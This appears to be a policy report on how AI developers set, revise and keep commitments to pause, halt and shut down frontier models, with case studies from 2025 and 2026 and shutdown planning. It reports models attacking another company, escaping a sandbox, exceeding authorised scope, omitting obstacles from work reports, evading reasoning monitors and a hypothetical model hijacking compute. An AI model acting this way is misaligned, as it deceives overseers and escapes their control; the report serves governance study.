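|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 28% |
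| Treating risks with safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Governance | 20% | 75% |

Every company scored below 25 percent for defining how much risk it would accept. Many thresholds depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition, which made them much less clear than the British government had recommended. Both findings suggest that an outsider may struggle to tell when a company must act.

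Most companies used phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for major responses to a threshold, including a pause in development, and often left it unclear who had the final decision or a veto. Many also promised to develop safeguards later instead of specifying them in advance. With this wording, a company could reach its threshold, consider a pause, decide against it and still keep its promise.

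The study measured only whether the documents contained commitments, not how good the commitments were or whether the companies kept them, so a careful company with a brief document would score badly. The scoring involved some subjective judgement, and the benchmark was demanding for an industry that had published its first framework only two years earlier. Anthropic's scores are out of date because it rewrote its policy in February 2026.

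California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, but Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what would count as a violation. A company that promises to consider appropriate action is much less likely to be fined than one that promises to pause at a precise test score, which the state can check. The law may therefore encourage vague wording unless regulators also insist on specific terms.

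### Why developers keep their discretion

Anthropic gave up a firm, unilateral promise to pause mainly because of competition. If one developer stops to improve its safeguards while others carry on, those with the weakest protections determine how fast the technology advances. The careful developer also becomes less able to do safety research on the most advanced models and to influence policy. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

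Anthropic's other reason is uncertainty. It found that its most accurate tests changed too often for the board to approve them in advance, and that fixed lists of safeguards for future models were too rigid. A precise rule might halt a harmless model because of an outdated test, or let a dangerous one through because the test missed a new ability. Anthropic therefore prefers to require a strong argument that a model is safe, without specifying how a developer should make it. The company admits that developers may differ greatly on what counts as a good argument, and it would like third parties to judge the arguments.

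The scores support this reason only in part. For analysing risks, the peer ceiling is only 28 percent, which suggests that nobody yet knows how to write a good numerical threshold. For governance, the peer ceiling is 75 percent and the median score is 20 percent, so most companies have not adopted practices that a competitor already uses. A company can name the person who can order a pause, or give internal auditors a role, without any new science. But seven of the twelve companies scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic documented a position similar to an executive risk officer.

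### What a company must show before it restarts

If a plan doesn't state the conditions for ending a pause, the company can resume whenever the pause becomes inconvenient, or may find that it has no agreed way to resume.

The framework that Stelling and colleagues use as their benchmark pairs a measure of how dangerous a model is with a measure of how well its safeguards work. When the danger reaches its threshold, the safeguards must meet a threshold of their own, and the company pauses until they do. For instance, a developer might resume only after a red team of a stated size had tried for a stated number of hours to extract weapons advice and failed. An outsider with access to the results could check whether the company had met that condition.

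The conditions in the leading frameworks are much looser. OpenAI can release a High model once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Meta's wording implies that it could resume development if it found a way to mitigate a critical risk. If Anthropic delays because it is ahead, the delay can end when the company makes a strong argument that the risk is contained or when it loses its lead. A competitor's progress could therefore release Anthropic from its promise even if the model were still just as dangerous.

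Restart conditions that companies announce during a pause can be just as open-ended. In August 2026 OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour, check its safeguards and gather more evidence of alignment. It did not say what results would be good enough to lift the hold. Its rule for individual tasks was more exact. If automated monitoring detects a likely breach of a critical security boundary, staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false alarm and are expected to pause the activity if they can't.

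Anthropic's November delay was to last until at least January, but the company published no test for ending it. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned that the company would extend the delay if security had not improved enough. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical post on a personal blog, objects that nobody outside Anthropic could confirm the original schedule or see when training began, and that Anthropic alone would decide when it was satisfied. The author accepts that a delay probably took place, because the company also disclosed one to investors in a filing where a false statement carries legal risk. That filing could not show outsiders whether the safety work was finished, so the objection to Anthropic alone deciding when to restart still stands.

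### Pausing together

If fear of losing ground makes companies reluctant to pause alone, an obvious remedy is for them to pause together. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett worked out such a scheme in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). It has five steps:

1. Developers or outside evaluators test the most advanced models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails the tests, its developer pauses certain research and development.
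3. Other developers learn of the discovery and pause related work.
4. The developers analyse the capability and put safety precautions in place.
5. Each developer resumes only when it meets set safety thresholds.

The third step differs most from an ordinary framework, because one company's test result triggers action by its competitors. The fifth sets a restart condition that applies to every company. Together, these steps mean that a company loses less by reporting a dangerous result, since its rivals no longer overtake it while it is stopped. However, a false alarm at one company could halt work at several, and competitors notified that a capability exists learn that it is achievable.

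Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to organise the scheme. In the purely voluntary version, each developer decides for itself whether to pause, and only public pressure enforces the scheme. In the second, developers sign an agreement to pause. In the third, they hire the same auditor to test all their models and agree to pause if any model fails. In the fourth, the law requires both the tests and the pause.

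The main legal objection to a coordinated pause comes from competition law, which restricts agreements between rivals to limit what they produce. An agreement to stop developing a product could look like a cartel, even if every member signed it for safety reasons. The risk is greatest for a signed agreement. A shared auditor would reduce direct contact between companies, but they would still have agreed in advance to stop together. Independent decisions to pause carry less legal risk, but they leave each company unsure whether the others will follow. A legal duty would largely avoid both problems because the government would order the pause.

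By late 2026 the heads of two leading developers were asking for shared rules. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei, the head of Anthropic, still called a stop or pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but he argued that the industry must slow down. He proposed legislation based on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves, and control over the pace of the most advanced development. He considers law the only way to ensure that most companies comply, UA.News reports.

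The speed limit is the closest of these proposals to an if-then rule. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will not use it for research meant to make future models more capable, though it may use it for safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days. Completing a new frontier model triggers the wait, so nobody has to prove first that the model is dangerous. As the Tech Trenches post points out, a weakness of the voluntary version is that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work.

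OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman have proposed common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A company would have to demonstrate adequate safeguards before its models crossed each limit, and the limits could rise as confidence in the safeguards grew. For the first limit, the company would mainly have to show that it could still monitor what its models were doing. Common standards would let a cautious company keep developing without falling behind less cautious ones. The proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits or what role governments would play.

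It also depends on a measure that all the companies can use. OpenAI favours combining perplexity, which indicates how well a model predicts the next part of a text, with other tests. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity values are hard to compare between companies and do not reflect improvements from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A model could therefore become much more capable without appearing to approach the limit. OpenAI has published results for its own models, but they come from internal code and outsiders cannot verify them.

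## Whether developers kept their commitments when thresholds were reached

Several times between May 2025 and September 2026, Anthropic or OpenAI had a model that had reached, or may have reached, one of the company's thresholds. Their actions in these cases are the best evidence of how far written plans can be relied on. A company keeps its commitment in full if it acknowledges that the threshold has been reached, has the promised response ready in time, and has not weakened the promise beforehand.

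| Decision | Did the company declare the threshold? | Was the response in time? | Did the text change first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: stricter safeguards for Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | No, but it could not rule the threshold out | Yes | Yes, Anthropic narrowed its security standard |
| OpenAI: "High" in biology, July 2025, and in cyber, February 2026 | It treated the models as High | Yes for customers, with gaps inside the company | Yes, OpenAI rewrote its framework in April 2025 |
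| Anthropic: version 3.0 of its policy, February 2026 | No | The promise to pause had not fallen due | Yes, Anthropic dropped the unconditional pause |
| OpenAI: "Critical" in cyber for GPT-6 Astra, August and September 2026 | Yes | Partly | No, and an expected revision was late |
| OpenAI: GPT-6.1 Astra withheld, September 2026 | The problem was behaviour, not a capability threshold | Yes | No known change |

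### Claude Opus 4

Anthropic applied its stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 without declaring that the model had crossed the weapons threshold, which its rule allowed. The safeguards were ready when the model came out, partly because Anthropic had started early. It had described the planned safeguards in its change log in October 2024, seven months before it used them.

Anthropic may have had a good reason to exclude sophisticated insiders from its security standard, but it relaxed the standard just before having to meet it. Outsiders can't tell whether the company would have met the older version on time.

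Not every revision loosened the policy. After October 2024, Anthropic added a threshold for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state weapons programmes. It also split its threshold for AI research in two, one for fully automating entry-level research and one for dramatically speeding up progress. It promised to reconsider its thresholds whenever it moved to a new set of safeguards. A company that learns from its tests will want to revise its plan, but outsiders struggle to distinguish such revisions from ones that make the plan easier to keep. The timing of a change is one of the few clues they have.

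### OpenAI's "High" ratings

OpenAI had rewritten its framework three months before the first of these ratings. In the 2023 trial version, OpenAI scored the risk that remained after safeguards. It could release a model only if that score was "medium" or below, and continue developing it only if the score was "high" or below. The April 2025 version drops the low and medium levels, and OpenAI now judges whether the safeguards on a model rated High are sufficient.

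The two rules could lead to the same decision about a model. But the older rule required OpenAI to rate the remaining risk on a scale with a fixed pass mark, so readers could see whether the model had passed. The newer rule depends more on judgement, so readers have to trust whoever makes that judgement.

OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion in the 2025 version. It reasoned that persuasion did not fit its definition of severe harm, which is thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The company kept other policies on political manipulation, but no level of persuasive ability would any longer trigger a response under this framework.

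In biology, the plan worked much as Karnofsky had hoped. OpenAI announced in June 2025 that its models were approaching the High threshold. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it then set out steps to strengthen safeguards, expand testing and bring in outside experts. In July it treated ChatGPT agent, a version of its chatbot that could carry out tasks on websites, as High. The public had about a month's notice, though the account of what OpenAI did during that month comes from OpenAI itself.

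The cyber rating followed in February 2026, with the coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. For a model rated High for cyber, the 2025 framework calls for security against theft and safeguards against misuse by customers. If the company uses the model internally on a large scale, the framework also calls for safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour.

The record is weakest on that last requirement. After its agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its monitoring had concentrated on the uses it considered riskiest and had not covered every training run or other use of a model with tools. The company later tested the safeguards on its released products and concluded that they would have prevented the attack, but it had not applied them where the agents were running. Whether this broke the framework depends partly on whether an evaluation counts as large-scale internal use.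 OpenAI's own safety group settles doubts about which models the framework covers, so outsiders who think the company broke its promise have nobody independent to ask.

### Anthropic drops the unconditional pause

Anthropic announced version 3.0 of its policy on February 24, 2026, replacing its 2023 promise to pause with promises that depend on what competitors do. No model had yet required Anthropic to pause or break the 2023 promise. But Anthropic was already finding it hard to rule out that its models had reached its threshold for automated AI research, so the 2023 promise could have required a pause fairly soon.

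Besides competition and scientific uncertainty, Anthropic had a reason to change its policy that concerned honesty. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that under the old policy, reaching a higher threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause. This gave the company an incentive not to declare that a model had reached one, which might have misled the public about the risk. A company may be more willing to admit a danger if doing so has less severe consequences.

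Karnofsky led the work on the new version. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal defence of the change, he argues that the policy was never as binding as people thought. Anthropic could always revise it, and had warned in the text that it might withdraw key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He concedes that it was easy to get the impression that the company was "binding ourselves to the mast", meaning that it could not back out later.

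Critics replied that Anthropic's own staff had given that impression. One commenter on Karnofsky's post on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write, recalled asking employees about the company's vaguer promise not to push AI capabilities forward. In almost every conversation, the employees contrasted that promise with the scaling policy, which they called an explicit commitment that outsiders should hold the company to. The commenter said Karnofsky was an exception, because his statements had seemed clear and consistent. Another participant disagreed, pointing out that Karnofsky had written a report in favour of if-then commitments.

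In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) treats the change as a matter of trust. He writes that Anthropic abandoned many commitments, including one not to proceed if that would be dangerous. He also notes that Karnofsky, who now regards the strategy of specific commitments as a mistake, was not at the company when it made them.

Karnofsky is right about the text, but the critics are more convincing about what the promise was for. A public commitment is useful because other people rely on it. Employees may take a job because of it, and legislators may decide that a law can wait. If people inside the company described the policy as firm, a clause allowing revision did little to warn those who relied on it. Version 3.0 describes more accurately what Anthropic will do and is better in that respect, but readers now have reason to discount its remaining promises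 too.

The argument about honesty is harder to assess. In August 2026 Anthropic published a 186-page report with safeguards for its most capable models. It said no pause would be necessary if it followed those safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). A long public report is the kind of candour the new policy was meant to encourage, but Anthropic both wrote the report and decided what followed from it.

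### GPT-6 Astra reaches "Critical"

On August 6, 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, which it had not yet released. It announced this the next day. Under the 2025 framework, OpenAI would "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that met a Critical standard, which was an unusually firm response for the industry.

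OpenAI paused only the internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and continued the rest. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) presents this slowdown as something the framework required, but the framework required a halt. OpenAI could reply that it only had to halt until it had specified the new controls, and its announcement already listed several: isolated test environments, restricted network access, stronger protection for the model weights, and monitoring of every use of Astra as an agent. On that reading, the halt could end almost as soon as it began, because a company can specify a safeguard long before it works.

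The larger problem was that OpenAI had not settled the Critical standard in advance. In April 2025 it expected to update the framework before any of its models reached that level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that on August 18, 2026, eleven days after the Astra announcement, OpenAI was still rewriting the document, most of which dated to 2023. Although nobody can say that OpenAI weakened this part of its promise first, it was deciding how safe a Critical model had to be while a valuable one waited for release, which if-then plans exist to prevent.

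Other parts of the response were more convincing. OpenAI acted while it was still unsure, and designated Astra as Critical only on September 1, by which time it had better evidence. Astra had achieved a perfect score on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks. Because the model might have seen some of the answers in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, a widely used browser component, that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two unreported flaws. Experts also watched it break out of a hardened browser's protections and run commands on the underlying computer.

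OpenAI also held back its largest reinforcement-learning run until August 28. It paused other training for two weeks during the same period, but it attributes that pause to the Hugging Face attack, so the pause is weak evidence that reaching the threshold made the company stop anything.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) dates the release to September 3, 27 days after the first warning. OpenAI restricted the most advanced cyber work to a small group of testers and planned to extend access to people defending computer systems. Everyone else got a version with tighter safeguards. OpenAI warned that its safeguards might block legitimate work, including tasks unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). So the company accepted some disruption to its customers' work as well as to its own research.

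It is less clear whether the safeguards were good enough. In OpenAI's tests with jailbreaks, Astra refused 91.5 percent of forbidden cyber requests, compared with 59 percent for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. About one in twelve still got past Astra, although an attacker would also have to evade separate classifiers and account monitoring. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard or impossible tasks and an opportunity to attack the surrounding security systems instead. GPT-5.6 Sol tried this in 56 percent of runs and Astra in none. These are large improvements, but OpenAI designed the tests, ran them and decided that the results were sufficient. It had not published a required score in advance.

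### GPT-6.1 Astra stays inside the company

Later in September, OpenAI decided not to release the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" (quoted in CBS News, *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, 2026). Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported that the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope during internal tests.

This trigger differs from the others because GPT-6.1 Astra's fault was in how it tended to behave, while OpenAI's three tracked categories concern capabilities. The framework covers behavior indirectly, by requiring the company's safety group to consider whether a High or Critical model could cause severe harm by itself before releasing it. One acceptable argument that it would not is that it consistently follows instructions, and straying outside them undermines that argument.

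To its credit, OpenAI withheld a finished product from sale when no published number required it to. But because it had not published the standard it applied, outsiders could not check whether the next model met it. That model, GPT-6.2 Astra, went on sale for professional use on November 17, according to *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026), the Brazilian magazine Exame's account of reporting by Axios. This was about seven weeks after the news that OpenAI had shelved its predecessor.

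*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reviews the system card, the document of test results that OpenAI published with the new model. The new model performed about as well as the original GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work, and in some tests it was better at evading monitoring of its reasoning. It also showed more signs of recognising that it was being tested, which makes the good results less reassuring.

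At release, OpenAI also declared that GPT-6.2 Astra was the first model it had sold that met its High level for AI self-improvement. A model meets this level if it helps OpenAI's researchers about as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. Mowshowitz gave the company credit for admitting this, but the admission committed OpenAI to fairly little, since the only response the 2025 framework lists for this level is stronger security.

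### Two wider measures

Individual cases may be unrepresentative, so studies that apply the same criteria to many companies are useful. In 2023, the White House obtained voluntary commitments from leading AI companies on matters such as testing, security and sharing information. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) checked whether 16 companies had kept these commitments.

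Researchers broke the eight commitments down into 30 yes-or-no questions, using the commitments' own wording, and answered them for each company. A company scored a point only if it had published enough evidence that it had done what it promised. The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, at 83 percent, and Apple lowest, at 13 percent. The worst results were for protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero.

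A zero meant that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, so a company could lose points for work it had done but not disclosed. This is a particular problem for security, where secrecy may be sensible, and companies had never agreed to publish evidence for most of the commitments. The study covers information only up to December 31, 2024, before any of the decisions discussed here, and the commitments it scored did not include a promise to stop at a capability threshold. The study is still useful because it shows that, more than a year after companies made public promises to a government, the public could confirm only about half of what they had promised.

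The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for strict controls on advanced AI, looked directly at pause pledges in its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July. The index covers nine companies and 37 indicators. The institute's staff collected public evidence up to June 3, and five of the companies also completed a survey. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, and the institute averaged the grades. Anthropic came first with a C+.

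The index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or cancelled earlier promises to pause unilaterally if their systems approached danger thresholds, and that some had made the promises depend on competitors. The reviewers accused the companies of moving the goalposts.

The grades reflect the reviewers' opinions about how much each indicator matters, and several reviewers are well known for their concern about advanced AI, as Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out. Mistral, a French company that received the lowest mark, objected that the method penalises developers who publish their models' weights. A different panel might have graded more generously. The claim about pause pledges is easier to check, because it rests largely on comparing old documents with new ones. For Anthropic, at least, the comparison clearly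 confirms the claim. But the evidence ends two months before OpenAI slowed work on Astra, so the index shows what companies had promised but not that they would refuse to stop.

### Why a sincere promise is hard to keep

A company may sincerely promise to pause and still decide not to when it reaches the threshold. Economists call this time inconsistency. The plan that looked best in advance no longer looks best to the people who have to carry it out.

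A promise to pause costs a company almost nothing when it is made. It can attract staff and reassure legislators, and the pause itself may be years away. Once a model reaches the threshold, the company loses money as soon as it pauses. Pausing may prevent a disaster, but the disaster might never have happened, most of the people it would have hurt have no connection with the company, and nobody pays the company for preventing it.

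Competition makes it harder for a company to pause. If a rival releases an equally dangerous model a few months later, the company that paused will have given up revenue to delay the danger only briefly.

A large enough penalty can change the calculation. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. In August 2026, Reuters cited an unnamed source who put Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year. At that rate, the company takes in about $178 million a day, so about 8 minutes of revenue would cover the fine. A penalty of $20 million a day would take about 11 percent of daily revenue.

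These percentages are based on the whole company's revenue, but a pause would usually affect only one new model while the older ones went on selling, so much less than $178 million a day is at stake. Even if a month's pause cost the company only 1 percent of that month's revenue, it would lose about $54 million by keeping its promise, against a $1 million fine for breaking it. With a fine of $20 million a day, a month of violation would cost $600 million, and keeping the promise would be cheaper. The state might count several violations, and bad publicity could cost more than any fine, but a company can't be sure of either in advance.

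The decisions of 2025 and 2026 fit this explanation fairly well. Both companies kept promises to add safeguards they had been building for months, but Anthropic gave up its promise to stop for an unknown length of time.

In the case of Astra, OpenAI met its new security standards while its competitors carried on, though it wrote that doing so had caused great cost and delay to its research. It also accepted monitoring that it estimated added about 20 percent to the computing needed to run the monitored models. But its agents had attacked another company only a few weeks earlier, and it was under unusual scrutiny. It is hard to know whether its plan would have been enough to make it take these steps without the attack.

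### Holding companies to older promises

Some critics think developers should honour "retroactive" if-then commitments, meaning the promises they would have made before the pressure began. A developer would imagine the plan a careful person would have written in, say, 2020, and follow it. That plan might well have required a pause if a model deceived people or pretended to share its developers' aims, and researchers have since observed both. The developer would then pause until safety researchers agreed on a remedy and the company had put it in place.

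Setting thresholds in advance is attractive because people get used to dangers that arrive gradually. A result that would have alarmed people in 2020 may seem normal in 2026 because last year's model came close to it. A developer setting the threshold in 2020 would also have been free of the pressure of a product waiting for release.

These plans are hypothetical, which weakens the argument. Whoever reconstructs them knows what models have done since and can choose milestones that lead to the conclusion they want. A real plan from 2020 might have required a pause when a chatbot could pass for a person in conversation, which most people would now consider a false alarm. A pause that ends only when safety researchers agree might also last indefinitely, because they disagree about a great deal.

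A more practical version would use plans that companies actually wrote. For example, OpenAI's 2023 trial framework would have required a score for Astra's remaining risk, and the company's finding that its safeguards were sufficient can't be converted into such a score. If companies had to report how each new model would have fared under their earlier frameworks, they could still change their rules, but readers would see what the changes had allowed.

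### What could bind a developer

California can penalize a developer for violating its own framework, but the developer can rewrite that framework if it explains the change. A developer in Anthropic's position in February 2026 could therefore have dropped its promise to pause without breaking the law. Legislators could close this gap by writing the duty to stop into law. A milder rule would delay any weakening of a framework, so that the old version still covered models already in training.

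A law also applies to rivals, which removes the main excuse for not stopping. But developers in countries the law does not reach may carry on. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reports that OpenAI called for international standards in September 2026, partly for this reason. The company argued that common standards could help solve collective action problems, in which everyone would gain from restraint but nobody wants to go first.

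If a company has a reason not to notice that its model has reached a threshold, an outside auditor without that reason should look at the results. Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments come with a means of public verification, such as a report six months later on what each company has done. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to overrule the safety group, and wants Google DeepMind to introduce independent audits. An auditor's findings depend on its access, and an auditor that relies on the company for its income may hesitate to deliver bad news. A good auditor makes a broken promise harder to hide, but doesn't reduce what a company would lose by pausing.

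A developer would lose less by pausing if its rivals agreed to pause too. By mid-2026 the heads of the leading developers had begun to speak favourably of the idea. According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic and OpenAI came out within days of each other in favour of having the option to slow or pause, and the head of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause. But all of them wanted several companies in several countries, including the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms everyone could verify. None offered to pause first, and they did not say what would start the pause, what would end it or who would decide.

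In November 2026, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic told Axios that some unreleased models were more capable than any model on sale and harder to control, Exame reports. They were debating whether to keep future models inside the companies or stop training more advanced ones. Neither company had committed to either option.

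## How a model is shut down, and what the stops of 2026 showed

A company may have to stop a model at night, while customers depend on it and copies of it are running in several places. *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how a developer could prepare for this. The paper defines a "deployment correction" as any step that limits a model already in use, from banning a single customer to destroying the model. Its procedure, adapted from the way cybersecurity teams handle break-ins, has four stages: preparation, monitoring, response and recovery.

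### What a shutdown plan has to settle

The plan must name who may order a stop, including who decides when nobody can reach the senior executives. Some stops must be automatic. If a model starts to explain how to design a pathogen, a filter has to block the text before it reaches the user, because nobody can take it back afterwards. But automatic limits cover only dangers that somebody foresaw, so staff must also be able to order a stop when the model hasn't reached any limit.

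O'Brien and colleagues don't recommend how widely a company should share this authority, but they describe Toyota's "Andon cord", which any production-line worker could pull to halt production. If many people have this authority, a company is less likely to miss an emergency but will have more needless stops. The right balance probably depends on who would suffer from a needless stop. Halting an internal test delays the company's work, so the engineer watching the test should be able to do it alone. Withdrawing a model that hospitals use could hurt patients, so a more senior person should decide unless the danger is immediate.

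The plan also has to specify what stops. O'Brien and colleagues list five kinds of correction, and the milder ones leave much of the service running.

| Correction | Examples | What remains available |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Ban particular people, or admit only an approved list | The full model, for those who still have access |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of requests, users or applications | The full model, more slowly or for fewer people |
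| Restrict capabilities | Filter dangerous answers, shorten the text the model can take into account, stop customers retraining it | The model without the function that caused concern |
| Restrict uses | Ban high-stakes applications, cut the model off from other software | The model for other purposes |
| Shut down | Withdraw the model, cut the power to its machines, delete it, or bar its return until independent reviewers approve | Nothing, unless the developer has arranged a replacement |

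These measures mostly apply to a developer's public service, but a model usually runs in other places too. Partner companies may offer it from their own data centres, the developer's staff may use it, and training may still be producing new versions. Closing the public service doesn't stop any of this, so O'Brien and colleagues recommend keeping a full record of who has access to the model, who holds a complete copy and where it runs. The record would also include the companies that rent out computing power, which may be able to help shut a model down.

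When a developer shuts down a model, customers need a replacement, which could be an older model, ordinary software or a person. The older model may have the same fault, so the developer sometimes has to withdraw several versions at once. The developer can also keep the current model running for a few approved customers whose work is critical to safety. O'Brien and colleagues want developers to agree replacements with safety-critical customers in advance and write them into contracts. They also recommend that contracts guaranteeing a minimum level of service make an exception for emergencies. Without one, a developer would come under pressure to switch a dangerous model back on.

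For the same reason, the developer should tell safety-critical customers about the stop first, then other businesses, and then individual subscribers, for whom an email and a public announcement may be enough. The developer should alert the relevant government agencies as soon as it confirms a serious incident. It should set up contacts with them beforehand, because a cyberattack and a biological threat call for different agencies. Other AI companies may need a warning if their models are likely to have the same fault.

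Investigators will need records of what the model did. Wiping a compromised machine may be the quickest way to make it safe, but it also destroys evidence, so the plan should have staff copy the machine's contents first. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), a follow-up report, lists continuous logging among the things deployment corrections depend on.

Somebody then has to check that the stop worked. The check should cover every place on the developer's list and should not rely on the word of the people who carried out the order. Staff also need practice. O'Brien and colleagues recommend training them for the likeliest and the most damaging events, and for behaviour that nobody has seen before. They don't say how often to train, but they recommend updating the plan when the staff, the technology or the risks change. Those updates would also be a sensible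 time for a rehearsal. A useful rehearsal would switch off a real test copy and time the shutdown, since a discussion alone won't reveal practical problems such as an expired password.

Finally, the plan needs to set a condition for restarting the model and name someone to apply it. O'Brien and colleagues recommend extensive testing before a restart, ideally with outside auditors and red teams, and an "extremely high bar" if the model has proved capable of catastrophic failure. If the developer can't find a reliable fix, it should consider retiring the model.

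### An invented emergency, hour by hour

O'Brien and colleagues illustrate their procedure with a hypothetical case. A language model with internet access has been in public use for a week. At 1 a.m., one copy of the model is trying to develop a universal antiviral at a user's request and decides it needs more computing power. It intercepts requests on their way to other copies and replaces them with parts of its own task. About 15 percent of requests get irrelevant answers, rising to 30 percent over the next hour.

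The developer's system automatically cuts off everyone except a short list of essential customers if users mark more than 3 percent of answers as unsatisfactory. But only about one bad answer in ten reaches a person who could mark it, because automated systems receive the rest. If the limit applies to all answers, users can mark at most 1.5 percent of them in the first hour. The share marked can't reach 3 percent until about 3 a.m., and then only if every user who sees a bad answer reports it. The model therefore misbehaves for two hours before even a well-designed automatic stop takes effect. A limit of 1 percent could have worked within the first hour, but it would also have caused more false alarms.

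The security team on the night shift studies the requests that are still coming through. All the requests concern biology, and a few customers confirm that they never sent them. By 5 a.m. the team concludes that somebody has hacked the service. The chief executive and the head of security are asleep, but the written plan allows the team's leader to shut the model down without them. The team alerts its contacts in government and the companies that supply the computing power.

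The team discovers only afterwards that the model itself was responsible. The developer keeps it offline, cancels further training, and doesn't bring back any earlier model until it has checked whether that model could do the same. The team was right to stop the model before understanding the cause, and could do so because the plan didn't require a diagnosis first. But leaving the essential customers connected meant they went on using a compromised model for about two more hours.

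### California's SB 1047

The fullest legal text on shutting down a model is the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024). The bill passed both houses in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it the next month, as Longterm Wiki records. It would have applied mainly to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations at a cost of more than $100 million.

The bill defined a "full shutdown" as stopping three things:

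- the training of the model;
- the model itself, wherever the developer controls it;
- every derivative that the developer controls, including plain copies and versions that somebody has modified or combined with other software.

This definition covers internal use and training as well as the public service. Before it began training, a developer would have needed to be able to carry out such a shutdown promptly. When it carried one out, it would have had to take into account the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

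Developers would also have had to write a safety protocol describing "in detail the conditions under which a developer would enact a full shutdown". It would have had to be objective and specific enough for an outsider to tell easily whether the company had followed it. A promise that the company "may consider" a pause, typical of the frameworks Stelling and colleagues scored, would probably have failed this test. The company would also have had to publish the protocol with sensitive parts removed, show the full text to the state's attorney general on request, and hire an outside auditor every year from 2026.

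The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down a customer's training runs and models. This ability would have been useful if a developer refused to act or lost control of its own systems, but the bill did not specify when operators should use it.

The bill also did not define "promptly" or require the protocol to include other parts of a usable plan, such as rehearsals, checks that the shutdown had worked, and restart conditions. Developers would have chosen their own conditions for a shutdown, so a company could have met the requirement with conditions so extreme that they would almost never apply. The state could have argued, however, that this fell short of reasonable care.

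The penalties were much larger than those California later adopted. For a first violation that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the state could have sought up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later violations. For a model trained with $100 million of computing power, the maximum would have been $10 million for the first violation and $30 million for later ones, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53. A required shutdown mechanism has since returned in a federal proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, according to Assodigitale's *Studio* (2026).

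### What a shutdown cannot reach

Nobody can recall published weights, so O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework, calling the restrictions "largely unenforceable" for such models. SB 1047 likewise limited a full shutdown to copies under the developer's control. A developer that publishes weights can therefore use a shutdown plan only before publication.

In another of their hypothetical cases, a leak at one company forces a competitor to shut down its model. Someone leaks the company's strongest model, and people use it to invent attacks that defeat the filters on the competitor's more capable model. The competitor can't repair its filters fast enough and withdraws its model completely. It considers keeping trusted customers connected, but decides against it because attackers could take over their accounts. The leaked model stays in circulation throughout, and the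 competitor restores its service after using a copy of it to train better defences.

A shutdown also can't undo what a model has already done. If a user has received a pathogen design and passed it on, closing their account will not contain it, though further restrictions may stop others from getting one.

The other limit is that services built on a model can fail when it stops. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours in 2016, and Meta withdrew its Galactica model after three days in 2022. Few services depended on either by then. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will become less willing to withdraw models as customers build more on them, and in some industries a sudden failure could kill people. Full withdrawal is still possible. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 went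 offline for several weeks in 2026 because of export controls.

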